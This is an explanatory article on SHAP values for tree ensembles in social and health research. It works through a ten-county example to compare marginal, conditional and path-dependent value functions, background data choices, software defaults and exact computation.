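# SHAP values for tree-based regression models in social and health research

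## What a SHAP value is

SHAP values divide one prediction of a statistical model among the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts 100 deaths per 100,000 people for one county and 77 on average over all counties. The SHAP values of poverty, smoking and the model's other inputs can be positive or negative, and they add up to the difference of 23. The name is short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations" and refers to Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician who worked out the underlying rule in game theory in the early 1950s to determine how players should share what they earn together. In health and social research, SHAP values are mostly used with models built from decision trees, which often predict better than linear regression but have no coefficients to report.

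### Trees, forests and boosting

A regression model predicts a number, such as a death rate, from other numbers. Each row of the data is an *observation* (a county, a census tract, a person, a month) and each input is a *feature* (the county's poverty rate, its smoking rate). Linear regression multiplies every feature by a coefficient and adds the products to a constant:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_Mx_M$$

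A linear model's coefficient is easy to report because it means the same thing in every row. One more percentage point of poverty changes the prediction by the same amount whether a county has many smokers or few. But if smoking goes with extra deaths only in poor counties, the model can't show this with a single smoking coefficient, unless the researcher suspected it beforehand and added the product of smoking and poverty as a feature.

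To fit a decision tree, the algorithm tries every feature and every cut-off, picks the split that most reduces the squared error of the predictions, and then repeats the search inside each of the two resulting groups. When the splitting stops, each final group (a *leaf*) predicts the average outcome of the training observations in it. A single tree is easy to follow from top to bottom. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) describes a tree he grew in the 1970s to predict how long criminal cases took from arraignment to sentencing. One of its splits singled out District N for long delays. After he showed the tree to Colorado's assembled judges, he overheard one tell another that it confirmed a suspicion about the district.

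Single trees are good but not great predictors, and they are unstable. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. His remedy was to combine many trees. In a random forest, which he described in *Random Forests* (2001), the algorithm trains each tree on a new sample drawn with replacement from the original training set, so each tree misses about a third of the observations. At every split, it considers only a small random group of features. A regression forest averages the predictions of its trees. The forest had a lower error rate than the single tree on all ten classification data sets in Breiman's essay. On the diabetes data, the forest's error rate was 24.2 percent and the single tree's was 25.3 percent. On handwritten letters, the rates were 3.4 and 12.4 percent. He reports similar gains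 for regression.

Gradient boosting adds trees together instead of averaging them. With squared error loss, it starts from a constant, usually the mean outcome, and fits a small tree to the errors. It adds a fraction of that tree's predictions to the running total, recalculates the errors, and fits the next tree to them, repeating this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. XGBoost and LightGBM, two packages common in applied work, use this method. Forests and boosted models are both called *tree ensembles*.

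Neither kind of ensemble contains anything like a coefficient. Poverty may appear in three hundred trees, at different cut-offs, above smoking in some and below it in others, and the effect of changing it depends on the county's other features. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and forests F. Software prints "feature importance" scores for a whole ensemble, such as the total error reduction from all splits on a feature. These scores rank poverty against smoking for the model overall, but they do not explain why the prediction for a particular county is high.

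Researchers put up with this because the ensembles tend to be accurate on the sort of data they have. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) compared boosted trees with a linear model and a neural network on three medical data sets, and the trees were the most accurate on all three. In predicting the length of hospital procedures (147,000 procedures, 2,185 features), the boosted trees reached an R² of 0.674, against 0.629 for the better of the other two models. Linear coefficients are easy to read, but they can also be wrong. In a simulation from the same paper, where the outcome depended only on age and body mass index, a linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features once the effect of body mass index was moderately curved.

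### Ten counties

The arithmetic of SHAP values is easiest to see in a model small enough to check by hand. In this invented example, a single tree predicts deaths per 100,000 people for ten counties, each with low or high poverty and low or high smoking. The tree splits on poverty first and predicts 60 for every low-poverty county. It then splits the high-poverty counties on smoking, predicting 70 if smoking is low and 100 if it is high.

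| Number of counties | Poverty | Smoking | Predicted deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | low | low | 60 |
| 1 | low | high | 60 |
| 1 | high | low | 70 |
| 4 | high | high | 100 |

The two features are strongly correlated, as they are in real counties. The tree also contains an interaction, because smoking changes the prediction by 30 deaths where poverty is high and not at all where it is low. The mean prediction over the ten counties is (5 × 60 + 70 + 4 × 100) / 10 = 77. This is the *baseline*, the model's prediction for a county about which nothing is known.

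Each of the four counties with high poverty and high smoking has a prediction of 100, which is 23 above the baseline. To split the 23 between the two features for one of these counties, we need a prediction for when only one feature is known. A tree cannot run with a missing value, so the usual method is to fill in the unknown feature with its value from each of the ten counties in turn and average the predictions. If only the county's high poverty is known, the five low smoking levels each give 70 and the five high ones each give 100, for an average of 85. If only its high smoking is known, the five low poverty levels each give 60 and the five high ones each give 100, for an average of 80.

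The ten counties whose values fill in for the unknown features are the *background data*, and the rule that assigns a prediction to each set of known features is the *value function*. In this example, it assigns 77 to no known features, 85 to poverty alone, 80 to smoking alone, and 100 to both. Other ways of handling the unknown features give different contributions.

With these four numbers one can tell the story of the county in two orders.

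| Order in which the features become known | Added by poverty | Added by smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty, then smoking | 85 − 77 = 8 | 100 − 85 = 15 |
| Smoking, then poverty | 100 − 80 = 20 | 80 − 77 = 3 |
| Average | 14 | 9 |

The two orders give different results because poverty and smoking interact in the model. High smoking raises the prediction by 15 once the county is known to be poor, but by only 3 before that. There is no good reason to prefer either order, so the SHAP value is the average of the two, which is 14 for poverty and 9 for smoking. Added to the baseline of 77, these give the prediction of 100.

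The SHAP value of 14 is the average change in one fixed model's prediction as the county's poverty becomes known, measured from the average prediction over the background data. It is easy to confuse with at least two other quantities. One is the change in the prediction if the county moved from high to low poverty and its smoking stayed the same, which would be a drop of 40, from 100 to 60. The other is the change in the prediction if the researcher refitted the tree without the poverty column. If the recorded death rates equalled the predictions in the table, the refitted tree would predict 92 for the county, the average of the five high-smoking counties, which is a drop of 8. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns against the second confusion in particular.

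### The general rule

With more than two features there are more orders to average. Write $N$ for the set of all $M$ features, $S$ for any subset of them, and $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. With $n$ background observations, and unknown features borrowed from them as above,

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\;x^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

where $x_S$ holds the known values of the observation under study and $x^{(k)}_{N\setminus S}$ holds the remaining values from background observation $k$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

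$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already known. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the earlier features, $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the later ones, and $M!$ orders in total. For two features, both weights are one half, and the formula gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 20 = 14 for poverty. For three features, the weights are one third when $i$ comes first, one sixth for each of the two cases with one feature ahead of it, and one third when it comes last.

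The *Shapley Values* chapter uses the example of a flat with a predicted price of €300,000, against an average of €310,000. The difference of −€10,000 could be divided into +€30,000 for the nearby park, +€10,000 for the floor area, nothing for being on the second floor and −€50,000 for a ban on cats. Calculating the cat ban's contribution exactly requires comparing predictions with and without it for all eight subsets of the other three features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the method became practical for tree ensembles only when fast algorithms arrived.

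The argument for averaging over orders is that it is the only method that satisfies four conditions for a fair division. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) state these conditions in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*.

1. Efficiency: the values add up to the whole gain, $\sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. For the example county, 14 + 9 = 100 − 77.
2. Symmetry: if two features add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them, they get the same value.
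3. Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
4. Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of two others, so are its Shapley values, $\phi_i(Av+Bw)=A\phi_i(v)+B\phi_i(w)$.

The null player condition does not guarantee a SHAP value of zero for a feature that plays no part in reaching a particular prediction. The one county with low poverty and high smoking has a prediction of 60, and its path through the tree ends at the poverty split without using smoking. But when poverty is unknown, high smoking raises the prediction from 77 to 80. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, smoking gets +1.5 and poverty gets −18.5. Under this value function, a feature gets exactly zero if no split anywhere in the model uses it.

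Linearity is the most important condition for tree ensembles. A forest averages its trees and a boosted model adds them, so one can compute SHAP values for each tree and then average or add those values. Linearity also means that SHAP values scale with the unit of the prediction. If the model predicted deaths per million instead of per 100,000, the SHAP values for poverty and smoking would be ten times as large, at 140 and 90.

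Shapley needed only three axioms. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics shows that Shapley's efficiency axiom already covers the null player, who adds nothing to any group. The axiom requires the members of a group $T$ to share exactly $v(T)$ whenever they alone determine the value of every group $S$, so that $v(S)=v(S\cap T)$. If a null player joins $T$, the larger group must share the same total, and since the original members already share all of it, the null player receives zero.

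People often read too much into the uniqueness theorem, which singles out one way of dividing only once $v$ is fixed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that explain predictions as sums, lists a fixed value function among the theorem's assumptions and stresses that the choice of function matters. In Shapley's setting, the worth of each group of players is given. The worth of a group of features is not, because no county has a poverty rate without also having a smoking rate. The 85 in the example is the average of ten predictions, five of which combine the county's poverty with low smoking, a combination that only one of the ten counties has. The axioms do not determine whether 85 was the right value to use.

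### The names SHAP uses

The SHAP literature restates the conditions under other names. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, bases its uniqueness theorem on three properties. *Local accuracy* is efficiency, meaning that the baseline plus the contributions equals the prediction. *Missingness* gives zero to a feature that is absent from the original input, and is close to a formality. *Consistency* means that if a feature adds at least as much to every subset in a second model as in a first, its value must not be lower in the second. Game theorists call this monotonicity. *Explainable AI for Trees* gives "additivity" as the game-theory name for local accuracy, but most textbooks use that word for the linearity axiom.

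Consistency is the property that matters in practice for tree models. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) illustrated this in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* with two small models of disease risk. Model A predicts 80 for a person with both fever and cough and 0 for everybody else. Model B is identical except that a cough adds 10, so it predicts 90 for a person with both symptoms. If equal numbers of people have each of the four combinations of fever and cough, the mean prediction is 20 for model A and 25 for model B.

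An older shortcut by Saabas explains such a prediction by following its path down the tree and crediting each feature with the change in the average prediction at its split. Model A splits on fever first, which moves the average from 20 to 40, so fever gets 20. Cough then moves it from 40 to 80 and gets 40. Model B splits on cough first, which moves the average from 25 to 50, so cough gets 25 and fever gets the remaining 40. Cough matters more in model B than in model A, yet its credit is lower, 25 instead of 40, only because cough is higher in the tree. SHAP values average over both orders, giving 30 to each symptom in model A, and 35 to cough and 30 to fever in model B. Lundberg and colleagues show that two common importance scores for whole models, total error reduction and number of splits, have the same flaw.

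They also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60 extra points of risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an even split. This is modest support, since model A treats the two symptoms identically and almost any notion of fairness would suggest splitting the points evenly. The result does count against the shortcut, because its split of 20 and 40 was the least popular of the three main answers.

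### Linear regression as a check

For a linear model the whole apparatus collapses into something familiar. Knowing feature $j$ replaces its average over the background data, $\bar{x}_j$, with the observation's own value $x_j$. Because the model only adds terms, that changes the prediction by the same amount whichever other features are already known. Every bracket in the Shapley formula is equal, the weights add up to one, and

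$$\phi_j=\beta_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean. This formula assumes that the value function draws unknown features from the background data regardless of the values of the known ones. It fails when features are correlated and the value function draws the unknown features conditional on the known ones.

If the recorded death rates in the ten counties equalled the tree's predictions, least squares would fit $f = 57 + 25\,\text{poverty} + 15\,\text{smoking}$, with 1 for high and 0 for low. Half of the counties are high on each feature, so both means are 0.5. For the county with high poverty and high smoking, the contributions are 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 and 15 × 0.5 = 7.5. The baseline must be the mean prediction, 77, so that 77 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 97, the linear model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee's statement of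 the linear case gives the intercept, here 57, as the baseline, which would make the sum 77 instead of 97.

The linear model's figures are close to the tree's 14 and 9, but the two models behave differently across counties. In the linear model, high smoking contributes 7.5 in every county that has it, whereas in the tree it contributes 9 where poverty is high and 1.5 where poverty is low. SHAP values recover this dependence on the county's other feature values from a tree ensemble, which a column of coefficients cannot do. Because of this dependence, no single number per feature can represent its contributions in all the counties.

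### Where the method came from

In *A value for n-person games* (1953), Shapley asked what a player should expect to gain from entering a cooperative game, and stated in the introduction that three axioms "suffice to determine the value uniquely". Lipovetsky and Conklin used this value in 2001 to divide credit among correlated predictors in linear regression, which meant refitting the model on every subset of features. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the method to machine learning in papers from 2010 and 2014. They kept the fitted model and averaged its predictions over sampled values of the unknown features. They also noted the case of linear models.

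In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods of explaining predictions, some of them designed for neural networks and with no apparent link to game theory, all describe a prediction as a baseline plus one term per feature, and that within this class only the Shapley values have the three properties. They also named the result and published software. A month later, *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) argued that the attribution methods then used for trees had every desirable property except consistency. The 2018 paper with the fever and cough models supplied a fast exact algorithm, Tree SHAP, which its developers had already merged into XGBoost and LightGBM. The 2019 preprint *Explainable AI for Trees* expanded this into a toolkit called TreeExplainer, and a journal version came out in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. From then on, anyone who could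 fit a boosted model to county data could get SHAP values for every county with a line or two of code.

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper defined $v(S)$ as the expected prediction among observations that share the known feature values. It treated borrowing the unknown values from all the data as an approximation that assumes the features are independent. Whitehouse and colleagues report that later work has mostly switched to borrowing from all the data, as in the ten-county example, and that SHAP's developers came to recommend it.

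## Choosing what each observation is compared with

For the county with high poverty and high smoking, the tree predicts 100 deaths per 100,000, and the baseline is 77. Researchers agree on both numbers but disagree on what the prediction should be when only poverty or only smoking is known. Three rules for handling the unknown feature are in common use, and they usually divide the 23-death difference differently when features are correlated. The researcher also has to choose the background data, which are the counties the rule compares this one with.

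### Three rules for an unknown feature

The *marginal* value function takes the unknown features from every background observation, whatever the known features are:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

Here $X$ is a random observation from the background data. This is the rule used so far. It gave 85 for poverty alone and 80 for smoking alone, which led to the SHAP values of 14 and 9.

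The *conditional* value function averages the model's predictions over only those observations that share the known values:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Of the five counties with high poverty, one has a prediction of 70 and four have predictions of 100, so poverty alone now gives an average prediction of 94. Of the five with high smoking, one has a prediction of 60 and four have predictions of 100, so smoking alone gives 92. High poverty raises the prediction by 17 instead of 8 because most poor counties also have many smokers. Averaging over the two orders gives ½ × 17 + ½ × 8 = 12.5 for poverty and ½ × 15 + ½ × 6 = 10.5 for smoking.

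The *path-dependent* value function needs no background data. Every node of a fitted tree stores the number of training observations that reached it, and the algorithm uses these counts as weights. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, write the rule as a recursion. For a node $j$ with $n_j$ training observations and children $l$ and $r$,

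$$G(j)=\begin{cases}\text{the value of the leaf} & \text{if } j \text{ is a leaf}\\[2pt] G(\text{the child that } x \text{ falls into}) & \text{if the split at } j \text{ uses a feature in } S\\[2pt] \dfrac{n_l}{n_j}\,G(l)+\dfrac{n_r}{n_j}\,G(r) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and $v_{\text{path}}(S)$ is $G$ at the top of the tree. For an ensemble, the algorithm adds or averages the results over the trees.

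If only the county's high poverty is known, the algorithm follows the high-poverty branch and averages the two leaves below it, giving 70 a weight of 1/5 and 100 a weight of 4/5, to get 94. If only its high smoking is known, the algorithm averages over both sides of the first split, which is on poverty. Half of the training counties went each way, so 60 on the low-poverty side and 100 on the high-poverty side get equal weight, and the average is 80. Poverty's SHAP value is then ½ × 17 + ½ × 20 = 18.5, and smoking's is ½ × 3 + ½ × 6 = 4.5.

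The three rules would agree if poverty and smoking were independent, but the two are related in these ten counties. Most features that social researchers use are also related to one another.

### Two trees with the same predictions

In the path-dependent calculation, the 94 for poverty matches the conditional rule and the 80 for smoking matches the marginal rule, because poverty is at the top of the tree. The algorithm reaches the smoking split inside the high-poverty branch, where the training counts reflect the link between poverty and smoking. At the poverty split it has not yet used smoking, so it weights the branches as if high smoking carried no information about poverty. It gives the high-poverty branch a weight of one half, although four out of five high-smoking counties are poor. Zhou, Chen and Hu (2022), in *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees*, call this the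 path dependency problem.

A second tree splits on smoking first and then splits both groups on poverty, with leaves of 60 and 70 under low smoking and 60 and 100 under high smoking. It makes the same prediction as the first tree for every county, but now poverty alone gives 85 and smoking alone gives 92.

| Value function | Poverty alone | Smoking alone | SHAP value of poverty | SHAP value of smoking |
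|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, either tree | 85 | 80 | 14 | 9 |
| Conditional, either tree | 94 | 92 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| Path-dependent, poverty split first | 94 | 80 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| Path-dependent, smoking split first | 85 | 92 | 8 | 15 |

The two trees give every county the same prediction, but with path-dependent values, poverty matters four times as much as smoking in one tree and about half as much in the other. The marginal and conditional values depend only on the predictions, so they are the same for both trees.

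A single tree trained on these data would split on poverty first, because that reduces the squared error by 2,890, against 2,250 for smoking. But a random forest that considers one random feature at each split would start with smoking, as the second tree does, in about half of its trees. In a forest with equal numbers of both trees, the path-dependent values would be 13.25 for poverty and 9.75 for smoking, exactly halfway between the marginal and the conditional values. Averaging over many trees reduces the effect of split order, but the resulting values mix the two definitions in a way the analyst did not choose.

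Filom and colleagues demonstrated the same defect with two trees. Both trees predict 2.03 in the lower half of a square, 1 in the upper left quarter and 2 in the upper right quarter, but one splits first on the vertical feature and the other on the horizontal one. The data are distributed so that the two first splits reduce the variance, which is the training algorithm's criterion, by nearly the same amount. For the 27 percent of observations in the upper left quarter, the horizontal and vertical features contribute −0.49 and −0.25 in the tree that splits on the vertical feature first, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. A small change in the training sample could therefore swap the top feature for more than a quarter of the data without changing any prediction.

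Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* that path-dependent values need not approach the marginal ones even with unlimited data. They also trained boosted trees on simulated data with two features whose correlation was only 0.3. As the sample grew, the error of values computed with the marginal rule fell substantially, but the error of the path-dependent values did not shrink.

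The gap is often large on real data. Liu and colleagues fitted boosted trees to 96 benchmark datasets and used the marginal value function to break each model into main effects and interactions. The path-dependent shortcut misestimated the average size of the leading components by more than 30 percent in 33 of the datasets. In one example, the model used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With the marginal rule, the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the prediction for husbands of prime working age and was near zero or slightly negative for wives. With the path-dependent rule, it was zero for both. A sociologist reading the second result would conclude that the model treats age the same way for husbands and wives.

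### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Conditional values do not depend on the tree's structure, but they can give credit to a variable the model ignores. Suppose a different model ignores poverty and predicts 50 deaths where smoking is low and 100 where it is high. Its average prediction over the ten counties is 75, so the prediction for the county with high poverty and high smoking is 25 deaths above average, and these are divided between poverty and smoking.

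Under the marginal rule, poverty alone leaves the prediction at 75 and smoking alone raises it to 100, so poverty gets 0 and smoking gets 25. Under the conditional rule, poverty alone raises the prediction to 90, because four of the five poor counties have high smoking. Poverty then gets ½ × 15 + ½ × 0 = 7.5 and smoking gets ½ × 25 + ½ × 10 = 17.5. An official who read those numbers would wrongly think that the model's predictions depend on poverty.

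*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an extreme version of this case, in which the model returns the value of one feature and a second feature always equals the first. The conditional rule gives the second feature half of the credit, even though the model doesn't use it. This violates no axiom, because the null player condition applies to the value function, and the unused feature contributes to the conditional value function. But researchers who ask for the axiom usually want it to hold for the model, so that a feature the model doesn't use gets no credit.

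Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the general formula for a linear model with two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of $\rho$:

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

The first term is the marginal value, and the second moves credit between the features in proportion to their correlation. If $\beta_1$ is 0, the first feature still gets $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. In the ten counties, the correlation between poverty and smoking is 0.6, and smoking's coefficient on the standardised scale is 25, so the formula gives 0.3 × 25 = 7.5, as before. For the linear model fitted to the ten counties in the previous section, this county's marginal values were 12.5 for poverty and 7.5 for smoking, and its conditional values are 11 and 9.

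Rozenfeld's main objection is that the conditional method assumes that each feature causes the other, on no evidence except a correlation. If poverty always came first in the order, as it would if poverty caused smoking, the conditional rule would attribute 17 of the original tree's 23 deaths to poverty and 6 to smoking. If smoking always came first, it would attribute 8 to poverty and 15 to smoking. The conditional SHAP values, 12.5 for poverty and 10.5 for smoking, are the averages of these two splits.

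People who favour conditional values can reply that this is a claim about information. Someone who learns that a county is poor should expect more smokers there, whichever way the causes run. They can also argue, as Zhou and colleagues report from Frye and co-workers, that a researcher who looks only at marginal values can miss a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive characteristic. For example, a model of loan refusals may leave out race but include neighbourhood features closely correlated with it. The conditional rule can assign a contribution even to a variable that the model never received, which some researchers want.

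I would still keep this information apart from the SHAP values. In the smoking-only model, the average prediction is 90 in poor counties and 60 in the others. A table of those two averages shows how predictions differ by poverty without implying that poverty is in the model. The conditional rule is also harder to apply with many features. In the example, five counties share each known value, but with thirty features measured to a decimal place, no two counties match. The rule then needs a statistical model of how the features vary together, and errors in that model end up in the SHAP values.

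### Combinations that hardly any county has

The standard objection to marginal values is that they rely on predictions for combinations of features that are rare or impossible in reality. Half of the combinations behind the 85 have high poverty and low smoking, which only one real county has. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model that uses age and possession of a driving licence as features, where the marginal rule requires predictions for licensed drivers under 16.

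A tree makes a prediction for any combination of feature values, but that prediction may be based on very little data. The leaf that predicts 70 contains a single county. If that county's death rate had been 90 instead of 70, the marginal value of smoking for the county with high poverty and high smoking would fall from 9 to 3, and the conditional value would fall from 10.5 to 7.5. One unusual county therefore changes the marginal value twice as much as the conditional value, even though its smoking level differs from that of the county being explained.

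Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal rule by separating two things that share a name. One is the county's actual poverty rate, which has causes and effects in the world. The other is the number in the poverty column that the researcher feeds to the model. Only the second kind of variable enters the calculation, and its causal role is simple, because the inputs determine the output. To learn what an input does, one sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs as they were. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, including the correlations among themselves, and the average output is exactly the marginal value function. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ means setting a variable instead of observing it,

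$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{N\setminus S})\bigr]$$

This is why software calls marginal values "interventional", meaning that the intervention is on the model's inputs. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Shapley Values* that the term covers causal explanations of the prediction algorithm and ignores real-world causal relations between the features. On this argument, Lundberg and Lee's 2017 shortcut of drawing unknown features from all the data was the right definition from the start.

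Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, which add less than their argument does. On simulated data and smartphone sensor data, they compared marginal and conditional SHAP values for linear models with a known answer, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. The marginal values came closer, but this was almost guaranteed because the known answer is itself the marginal value for a linear model.

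Rozenfeld argues that impossible combinations are a practical problem, caused by thin data or a model that extrapolates badly, and that researchers can partly remedy both causes, whereas the problem with conditioning is in its definition. Liu and colleagues make a more useful distinction between describing a fitted model and using it to learn about the population. A description of the model includes its behaviour on rare combinations. When the aim is to learn about the population, predictions for combinations with no data can distort the result, and the marginal values are only as good as the assumptions that stand in for the missing data.

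For tree ensembles in social research, marginal values are the better default because they give a feature the model doesn't use a value of zero, as readers expect. A cross-tabulation of the strongly correlated features, like the table of ten counties, is still needed to show which combinations have almost no observations. Contributions that depend on those combinations deserve little weight.

### Choosing the comparison group

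A marginal SHAP value is an average of one-to-one comparisons. If the background data contain a single county, the unknown features take that county's values, and the Shapley formula divides the difference between the two predictions among the features. Because Shapley values are linear, the result for a larger background is the mean of these single-county results. Here are the ten comparisons for the county with high poverty and high smoking.

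| Comparison county | Number | Its prediction | Poverty's contribution | Smoking's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low poverty, low smoking | 4 | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| Low poverty, high smoking | 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| High poverty, low smoking | 1 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| High poverty, high smoking | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average for poverty is (4 × 25 + 40) / 10 = 14, and for smoking it is (4 × 15 + 30) / 10 = 9. No single comparison gives these values, and a different mix of background counties would change them even if the model and the county stayed the same.

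Against the four counties with low poverty and low smoking, the baseline is 60 and the SHAP values are 25 for poverty and 15 for smoking. Against the five high-poverty counties, the baseline is 94 and the values are 0 for poverty and 6 for smoking. Poverty gets 0 in the second comparison because all the counties in it are equally poor, so poverty cannot account for any difference between them. The 0 does not mean that poverty is harmless or that the model ignores it.

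Applied studies usually choose a national, state or peer-group comparison. With all US counties as background, the SHAP values explain why a county's predicted death rate differs from the average prediction for all US counties. With only the counties of its own state as background, they explain why it differs from the state average, which may be what a state health department wants to know. Any feature with the same value throughout the state, such as a state cigarette tax, then has a SHAP value of exactly zero for every county. In a state where almost every county is poor, poverty's SHAP values will also shrink towards zero, and a report that doesn't state the background could easily present this as evidence that poverty matters little.

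Using a peer group shapes the result even more, because the researcher chooses which features the peers share. If the peers are counties with similar income and age structure, the contributions of income and age will be small, and the remaining features will account for most of the difference. This suits a question such as why one poor county does worse than other poor counties, but not a ranking of the causes of death. A map that uses a separate background for each state has a related problem, because contributions of +5 in Mississippi and +5 in Vermont are measured from different baselines.

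SHAP values also depend on how the background observations are weighted. An unweighted county background counts Los Angeles County, with its millions of residents, as much as a county with a few hundred. Suppose the four low-poverty, low-smoking counties each had three times the population of each of the others. Weighting the ten comparisons by population would lower the baseline to 69.4 and raise the SHAP values to 18.9 for poverty and 11.7 for smoking. Researchers can reasonably leave out the weights when studying places, but they need them to describe the average American.

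*Explaining a simple OR function*, a tutorial by SHAP's developers, makes the same point with invented passengers on a sinking ship, where women and children survive and adult men die. The model predicts 1, meaning survival, for a young boy. Compared with all passengers, being young contributes +0.385 and being male −0.145. Compared with those who died, who were all adult men, being young contributes 1 and being male 0. Compared with the survivors, being young contributes +0.14 and being male −0.14, which cancel because the boy's prediction equals the baseline.

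Path-dependent SHAP values always use the counts from the training data, so a researcher with a national model who wants to compare an observation with its state or peer group has to supply a background dataset and compute marginal values.

### What the software does by default

TreeExplainer, the class for tree models in the Python package shap, has a default setting of "auto". According to the SHAP documentation, this gives marginal values if the user supplies background data and path-dependent values if not. The simplest call, which passes only the model, therefore produces path-dependent values. Liu and colleagues note that XGBoost and LightGBM also use the path-dependent variant.

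Version 0.47, released in March 2025, introduced the "auto" setting. Before that, the default was nominally "interventional". According to the documentation, the "interventional" setting requires background data, so a study that reported it but supplied none cannot have computed marginal values. In older studies, the line of code that created the explainer is stronger evidence of what was computed than the name of the setting.

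When researchers do supply a background dataset, SHAP keeps at most 100 rows unless they raise the limit, and draws a sample from anything larger. In *improve transparency concerning background samples*, a discussion among the developers, CloseChoice (2024) proposed a visible warning about this. Another participant thought that sampling was normal behaviour and that a warning on most runs would annoy people. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, version 0.52.0, from May 2026, added a low-priority log message, which Python does not display by default. The change list for the 0.53.0 release candidate of September 2026 mentions no change to the limit, so the cut to 100 rows still applies, although the TreeExplainer documentation recommends 100 to 1,000.

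The ship tutorial shows the effect of cutting the background to a sample. It supplies 40,000 passengers as the background, half of them young and half of them female, so three quarters should survive and the baseline should be very close to 0.75. The printed baseline is 0.7600, which is what a sample of 100 passengers with 76 survivors would give. With all the rows, the boy's contributions would have been about +0.375 and −0.125 instead of +0.385 and −0.145.

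For county data, the error from using a random sample as the background can be larger than the differences a researcher wants to discuss. If a large set of counties had the same mix as the ten in the example, a random background of 100 counties would give poverty's value of 14 a standard error of about 1.5 deaths and smoking's value of 9 a standard error of about 1.0. With 1,000 counties, the errors would be about a third as large. The errors do not average out across the map, because every county is compared with the same sample. In the 96 datasets of Liu and colleagues, the leading components were off by more than 30 percent in 9 datasets with a background of 100 rows and in 18 with 50 rows. Both backgrounds did far better than the path-dependent shortcut, which was off by that much in 33, but their errors are avoidable.

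CloseChoice suggested building the storage component with a higher limit, `shap.maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=1000)`, and passing that instead of the raw data. One user in the same discussion reported that no such approach worked with TreeExplainer, and CloseChoice replied that it should. A researcher can check an installed version by comparing the explainer's baseline with the model's mean prediction over the full background. If the two differ by more than rounding error, the software has used only a sample of the background. Where the full background is too slow, Liu and colleagues suggest computing the results with 100 rows and again with 200, and enlarging the background until the results stop changing.

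## Computing the values

A model with 30 features has a little over a billion subsets of features. Computing one county's marginal SHAP values directly from the Shapley formula requires the model's average prediction for each subset. With 3,000 background counties, that means 3.2 trillion predictions. At a million predictions a second, one county would take 37 days and all 3,000 counties would take 306 years.

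Sampling some of the subsets works for any kind of model, but the estimates vary from run to run, and making them stable takes a lot of computation. For a kidney disease dataset with 333 features, *Explainable AI for Trees* put the processor time for stable estimates at almost two days, and at more than three years for interaction values, which assign part of a prediction to pairs of features. Tree ensembles need no sampling, because a tree's structure allows an exact calculation that skips most of the subsets.

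### One leaf at a time

Because SHAP values are linear, software can compute them for each tree separately, then average them for a random forest or add them for a boosted model. Suppose a boosted model consists of the ten-county tree and a second tree that adds 4 deaths where smoking is high and subtracts 4 where it is low. For the county with high poverty and high smoking, the second tree contributes 4 to smoking and nothing to poverty. The model's path-dependent values are then 18.5 for poverty and 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 for smoking. Added to the baseline of 77, they give the prediction of 104.

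Linearity also applies inside a tree. A tree's prediction is a sum over its leaves, where each leaf adds its value if the observation ends up there and zero otherwise. The algorithms therefore compute each leaf's contribution to each feature's SHAP value and add up the contributions.

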